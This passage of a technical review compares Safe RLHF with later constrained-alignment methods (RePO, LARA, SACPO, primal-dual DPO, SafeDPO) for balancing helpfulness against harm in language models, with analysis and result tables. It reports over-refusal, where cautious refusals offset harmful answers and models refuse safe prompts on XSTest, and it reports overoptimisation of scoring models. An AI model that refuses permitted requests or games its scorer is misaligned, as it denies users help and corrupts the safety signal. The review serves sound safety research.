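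Safe RLHF, by contrast, requires the average cost to fall below a threshold but sets no lower limit on the cost or upper limit on the reward. As λ falls, there is less pressure to reduce the cost, but the constraint doesn't stop either score from moving into a range where it no longer tracks human judgement. Applying the idea from Moskovitz and colleagues would mean finding where each score stops tracking human judgement and setting limits there.

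### Safe responses that offset harmful ones

The constraint on average cost can also produce too much caution and too little at the same time, because very cautious responses offset harmful ones in the average (safety compensation). Suppose every harmful response costs +4. If safe responses cost −5 each, a threshold of −3 allows about 22% of responses to be harmful. If the safe responses become refusals that cost −10 each, the same threshold allows 50%, and the extra caution doesn't protect the users who receive the harmful responses.

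Peng and colleagues tested whether safety compensation occurs in training by choosing prompts on which Alpaca-7B already met the average limit, even though nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with an average constraint made the responses little safer. They repeated the comparison on two other sets of prompts, with five runs on each. By the end of training, about a third of the responses in a batch of 128 were still unsafe under the average constraint, compared with a few under their own method.

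That method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each cost C with max(C, 0) before averaging. Costs of +4 and −10 average −3, which meets the threshold used in the second and third rounds of Safe RLHF. RePO changes them to 4 and 0, which average 2, so the safe response no longer offsets the harmful one. In each training step, RePO trains only on reward for responses with costs of zero or below, and on both reward and cost for the rest. The weight on cost rises as long as any harmful responses remain, up to a set maximum, and never falls.

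The table compares the methods on two starting models. The reward and cost columns come from the released first-round scoring models, and the last column from GPT-4o on a separate set of mostly harmful prompts:

| Starting model | Training | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
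| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Instruction tuning only | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The Safe RLHF model that started from Alpaca-7B is the released Beaver-v1. Its average cost of −12.50 is far below the limit of zero used in its training, yet the cost model still scored more than 9% of its responses as unsafe. Its average reward was also lower than Alpaca-7B's. This is consistent with the first round making the model more cautious than the limit required and somewhat less helpful. Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3 might perform better, but Peng and colleagues did not test them.

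RePO did better than Safe RLHF on every measure in the table. The comparison on Llama 3.2-3B is the fairer one, because Peng and colleagues trained both versions themselves. However, the cost model that scored the responses had also guided the training, which favours any method that fits that model closely. When GPT-4o judged the responses, safety rates were lower for all the models, but RePO's was still higher than Safe RLHF's.

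Under RePO, the model gains nothing by lowering the cost of a response that is already safe, so it should have less incentive to refuse harmless requests. Peng and colleagues did not test this on harmless prompts such as those in XSTest. RePO's higher reward scores could come from fewer unnecessary refusals or from better answers to the risky prompts in the test.

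## Is the Lagrangian training stable, and does it beat a fixed weight?

In Peng and colleagues' test, Beaver-v1's average cost was −12.50, far below its limit of zero. Part of the reason may be that λ rises quickly and comes down late, so it keeps pushing the model towards safety after the model has met the limit.

### How λ rises and falls

Dai and colleagues alternate between updating the language model and updating λ. The rule for λ is

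ln λ(k+1) = ln λ(k) + α · λ(k) · J

where k counts the updates, α is a step size and J is the average cost minus the threshold. Working with the logarithm keeps λ above zero. It also puts λ on the right-hand side, so λ changes faster when it is already large.

If the average cost stays a fixed distance from the threshold, λ rises faster and faster when the cost is above it, but falls more and more slowly when the cost is below it. With α = 0.04, the value in the second and third rounds, and an average cost 2 above the threshold, one update moves λ from 1 to 1.08, but from 5 to 7.46. If the excess stayed at 2, λ would climb from 1 to about 4 in ten updates and pass 60 in fourteen. If the average cost were instead 2 below the threshold, λ would fall from 5 to 1 in about ten updates but need roughly fifty more to reach 0.2, where one update would lower it only to 0.197.

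Safe RLHF estimates J with a moving average of recent costs, so the estimate also lags. If the average covers eight batches and the true cost suddenly drops from 2 above the threshold to 2 below it, the average stays above the threshold for the next three batches and reaches it on the fourth. λ keeps rising in the meantime, even though the true cost is already below the threshold.

Two features limit the damage. Dai and colleagues divide the language model's update by 1 + λ, so that training in effect maximises

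(R − λC) / (1 + λ)

The weights on reward and cost then always add up to 1. Each gets half when λ is 1, but cost gets 83% when λ is 5 and 98% when λ is 60. A very large λ can therefore leave helpfulness with almost no influence, but it cannot make the update enormous. The underlying algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also removes the incentive to change a word's probability by more than about 10% from one batch of responses to the next.

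A cap on λ would be a more direct safeguard. The paper's equations and settings don't include one, so it is unclear whether the 2023 runs had one. Later code built on the Safe RLHF release does cap λ. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) set the cap at 10 in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, and *Safe RLHF-V* also used a cap.

The only published training curve, which covers about 300 steps of the first round, shows no runaway growth in λ or the average cost. λ is plotted from 0 to 6 and the average cost from −6 to 2. Dai and colleagues use the curve to show that λ shrinks once the model meets the limit. But α was only 0.01 in that round. In later rounds it was 0.04, so the same excess cost would drive λ up about four times as fast, and the paper shows no curve for those rounds.

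### What the team still set by hand

Dai and colleagues write that their approach adjusts the trade-off "automatically" on the basis of predefined thresholds. They changed several settings between rounds:

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost threshold | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Step size for λ (α) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Passes over the prompts | 3 | 3 | 4 |
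| Learning rate of the language model | Declining | Constant | Constant |

The paper does not explain these choices or report how different ones would change the results. It discusses sensitivity only for the reward and cost models, whose accuracy depended little on their settings. "Automatic" therefore means that training finds λ after people have chosen a threshold, a starting point and a step size.

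Setting a threshold is still more convenient than setting a fixed weight. A threshold of zero is the cost model's border between safe and unsafe, whereas the effect of a weight of 2 on cost is unknown until someone has trained a model with it. The advantage shrinks with a threshold of −3, which corresponds to no particular rate of harmful responses. The team also trained a new cost model each round, so −3 in round two was not exactly the same standard as −3 in round three.

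The best measurement of how much the threshold matters comes from a related method. Du and colleagues started from a model they had already trained with λ fixed at 2, then let λ adapt for 20 steps, using the Beaver unified cost model to track average cost. They tried four thresholds:

| Threshold | Harmlessness score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.47 | −12.34 |
| 1.495 | −3.05 | −9.96 |
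| 1.5 | −4.54 | −4.26 |
| 1.6 | −5.63 | 1.66 |

Moving the threshold from 1.495 to 1.5 changed the helpfulness score by 5.7 points. Such a small change in the limit shouldn't require such a different model, which suggests that the runs varied for other reasons or that the procedure was very sensitive. The table probably also contains a labelling error. Du and colleagues chose 1.495 as the best setting, but the printed scores for it are worse on both qualities than those for their model with λ fixed at 3. Swapped columns and reversed signs would explain this without changing the size of the jumps. The test used a much larger step size for λ (0.5) than Safe RLHF did, so although it shows that adaptive training can be unstable, it doesn't show that the 2023 runs were.

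### The comparison with seven fixed weights

In the fixed-weight runs, Dai and colleagues trained on R − νC, with ν set at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 alone compared each model's responses with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 and above did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both qualities, but by less than Safe RLHF did.

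Dai and colleagues think an adaptive λ works better because the right weight changes during training. A model that often produces harmful answers needs a large weight on safety, which an adaptive λ can reduce once the model meets the limit. A fixed weight stays the same, at the expense of helpfulness. They see the benefit of reducing the weight in the third round, which mostly improved helpfulness. They also point out that fixed weights need manual tuning, which makes it slow to adapt a model to a new use.

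Safe RLHF's lead has other possible explanations. The grid of weights has large gaps, and a weight of 1.5 or 3 might have done better than any of those tested. Chance may also have contributed. Two models that would each beat Alpaca-7B 80% of the time in the long run would typically differ by about 4 points in measured win rate on 200 prompts. But Safe RLHF beat all seven alternatives, which is less likely to happen by chance than beating one.

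The runs may also have differed in how strongly they penalised drift from the starting model. Safe RLHF includes its drift penalty in both the reward and the cost, so dividing by 1 + λ shrinks the two scores but leaves the penalty at full strength. The formula for the fixed-weight runs has no such division. If the team trained on it as printed, the drift penalty in a run with a fixed weight of 10 was 11 times weaker, relative to the scores, than in Safe RLHF with λ at 10. The models with high fixed weights could then have overoptimised harmlessness partly because they were freer to drift.

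### Why some fixed weight should do as well

In theory, adapting λ is a way to find a good weight, and a model trained with that weight from the beginning should end up in the same place. The argument uses strong duality, a result from the mathematics of constrained optimisation. Suppose training maximises average reward minus β times the drift from the starting model, subject to a limit on average cost. For any fixed λ, the best possible model gives each response a probability proportional to

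(probability under the starting model) · exp((R − λC) / β)

If at least one model has an average cost strictly below the limit, there is a value λ* for which this formula also gives the best model under the limit. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) also gives an upper bound on λ*. For example, if a very cautious model's average cost is 5 points below the limit, and its reward minus the drift penalty is 10 points lower than the best permitted model's, then λ* is at most 10/5 = 2.

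They also warn against simply fixing λ, a mistake known as the "scalarization fallacy". Without a drift penalty, a fixed weight can leave a harmful and a harmless response exactly tied, and training may settle on either. The drift penalty breaks such ties because it leaves only one best model for each λ. Even with the penalty, choosing a fixed λ is difficult in practice because nobody knows λ* in advance.

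Chittepu and colleagues simplify the search for λ in LARA, a method that needs no retraining. They prove that the ideal model's average cost never rises as λ increases, so if λ = 2 leaves the cost above the limit and λ = 5 brings it below, the right value lies between them and the next guess can be 3.5. LARA estimates the costs from sample responses to a small set of prompts, repeatedly halves the range until it finds λ, and then keeps λ fixed. In their experiments, LARA worked best when the model wrote several complete responses and returned the one with the highest R − λC. This version came close to methods that retrain the model but did not outperform them.

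At the exact solution, either the average cost equals the limit or λ is zero and the limit has no effect. Beaver-v1's average cost is far below its limit, which fits neither case well unless training Alpaca-7B on helpfulness alone would have made it just as safe. Training probably stopped before λ had settled, although Peng and colleagues used different prompts from those in training, which could explain some of the gap between the cost and the limit.

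Strong duality applies to an ideal case in which training can reach any possible model. A real network gets a few hundred updates from an algorithm that may not find the best solution, and Du and colleagues note that the problem may no longer be convex once a network has to represent the model. How λ changes during training can therefore matter in practice, as Dai and colleagues argue. They report no direct test of this, which would retrain from the start with the weight fixed at the value where λ settled and the same drift penalty, and repeat both the adaptive and fixed-weight runs several times. Their comparison shows that Safe RLHF did better than a coarse search over fixed weights, which is useful to a developer who can do only one run, but it does not show that adapting the weight achieves results that no fixed weight can.

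### Asking for a guarantee

LARA keeps the objective of Safe RLHF and calibrates λ. Other researchers also accept the constraint but want to know how often training will satisfy it. With this aim, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025), from a University of Massachusetts Amherst team that overlaps with LARA's, adds a safety margin during training and a separate test afterwards.

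The test runs the trained model on prompts held back from training and calculates an upper bound on its average cost:

sample average + t · (standard deviation / √m)

Here m is the number of test prompts and t depends on the accepted risk of error. With 4,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 8 and a 10% risk, the second term is about 0.16, so the sample average must be at least that far below the limit. If the bound is too high, the procedure returns no model. The guarantee assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. Like the theorem of Pandit and colleagues, it covers only the average of the cost model's scores.

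In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, every model the procedure returned met the limit. That is just enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 10%. On Llama 3.2-3B, the procedure and Safe RLHF both met thresholds of 0, −4 and −7, but Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12.

The Lagrangian training measurably failed to satisfy its own constraint, but this result comes from one run per threshold. The cost model also lacked the classification terms of the original, so a cost of zero does not separate safe from unsafe responses, and the target of −12 may have been arbitrarily hard. The same cost model was used both to train the models and to test whether they passed.

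With GPT-4o mini as judge, the new method beat Safe RLHF on helpfulness in 55 of 100 comparisons and lost 30, and on harmlessness it won 46 and lost 29. The same tests also provide outside support for the original claim, since Safe RLHF beat the instruction-tuned Llama model in 76 of 100 comparisons on helpfulness and 77 on harmlessness. For Qwen2.5-3B the figures were 73 and 61. However, Beaver-v3 is one model that turned out well, and its results can't guarantee that the next run would, or show how likely that is.

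### Dropping the reinforcement-learning loop

A third group of researchers keeps the separate labels but replaces the reinforcement learning with methods based on direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a language model on pairs of responses by making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. It needs no reward model, and the language model does not have to write new responses during training.

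Wachi and colleagues' method, SACPO, trains a model for helpfulness and then for safety. Because exp((R − λC)/β) equals exp(R/β) times exp(−λC/β), this should lead to the same ideal model as training for both at once. They call Safe RLHF "more complex and unstable" than ordinary RLHF. They infer this from its use of two scoring models and a multiplier that changes along with the language model, and they cite no repeated runs of Safe RLHF. SACPO requires someone to choose λ beforehand.

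They also report that SACPO improved Alpaca-7B's helpfulness and harmlessness more than Safe RLHF did. Du and colleagues got a different result when they compared the released models. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, Safe RLHF's Beaver-v3 scored higher than SACPO, its variant P-SACPO (which merges models to balance the two qualities) and their own method, primal-dual DPO, both with the first-round Beaver scoring models and with GPT-4. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, primal-dual DPO scored highest with the Beaver scoring models.

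Neither result isolates the training method. Beaver-v3 went through three rounds of labelling and red-teaming, while Du and colleagues trained on about 27,000 labelled pairs. The Beaver judges are also biased towards Beaver models, since the first-round reward and cost models were used to train Beaver-v1, from which Beaver-v3 descends. GPT-4's agreement with these judges makes it less likely that the bias explains Beaver-v3's whole lead. Du and colleagues accept their lower scores because their method needs less hardware, with most of the training running on a single graphics processor where Safe RLHF used eight.

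Their work also partly tests whether adapting λ helps. The 20 steps with an adaptive λ took less than an hour and clearly improved on the model with λ fixed at 2. However, that stage also added training and a cost model that the fixed version did not use. The Beaver unified cost model guided the changes in λ, and a related model trained on the same group's labels scored the result. Twenty more steps with λ held at 2 would have shown how much of the gain came from adapting it.

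Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) go further in *SafeDPO* and remove λ altogether. They return to the strict condition that no response may be unsafe. When annotators preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, SafeDPO reverses the pair, and when both responses were unsafe, it discards the pair. It then runs ordinary DPO with one extra setting that widens the gap between safe and unsafe responses. Unlike Dai and colleagues, the team tested its extra setting. The share of safe responses stayed high for values from 0 to 20, though a value of 50 made the model less helpful.

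Kim and colleagues trained SafeDPO and their own Safe RLHF model from the same version of Alpaca-7B, and had five annotators label two responses from each model to each of 100 prompts. SafeDPO scored 0.943 for safety and Safe RLHF 0.932, a gap of about two responses in 200, and their helpfulness scores were 0.499 and 0.497. The starting model scored 0.43 for safety but 0.868 for helpfulness, so by these annotators' standard both methods made the model much less helpful. Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast with earlier results to a different definition of helpfulness.

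XSTest, with GPT-5.1 as judge, separates the two methods more clearly:

| Method | Safe prompts refused, fully or partly | Safe responses to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness only | 0% | 14.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| P-SACPO | 1.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

Safe RLHF refused 8 of the 250 safe prompts and SafeDPO refused 31. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to Safe RLHF's limit on average risk, which allows some risk in borderline cases, whereas SafeDPO's ban on every unsafe response encourages the model to refuse them. SACPO and P-SACPO also limit average risk, and they score within a few points of Safe RLHF on both measures without an adaptive λ or reinforcement learning.
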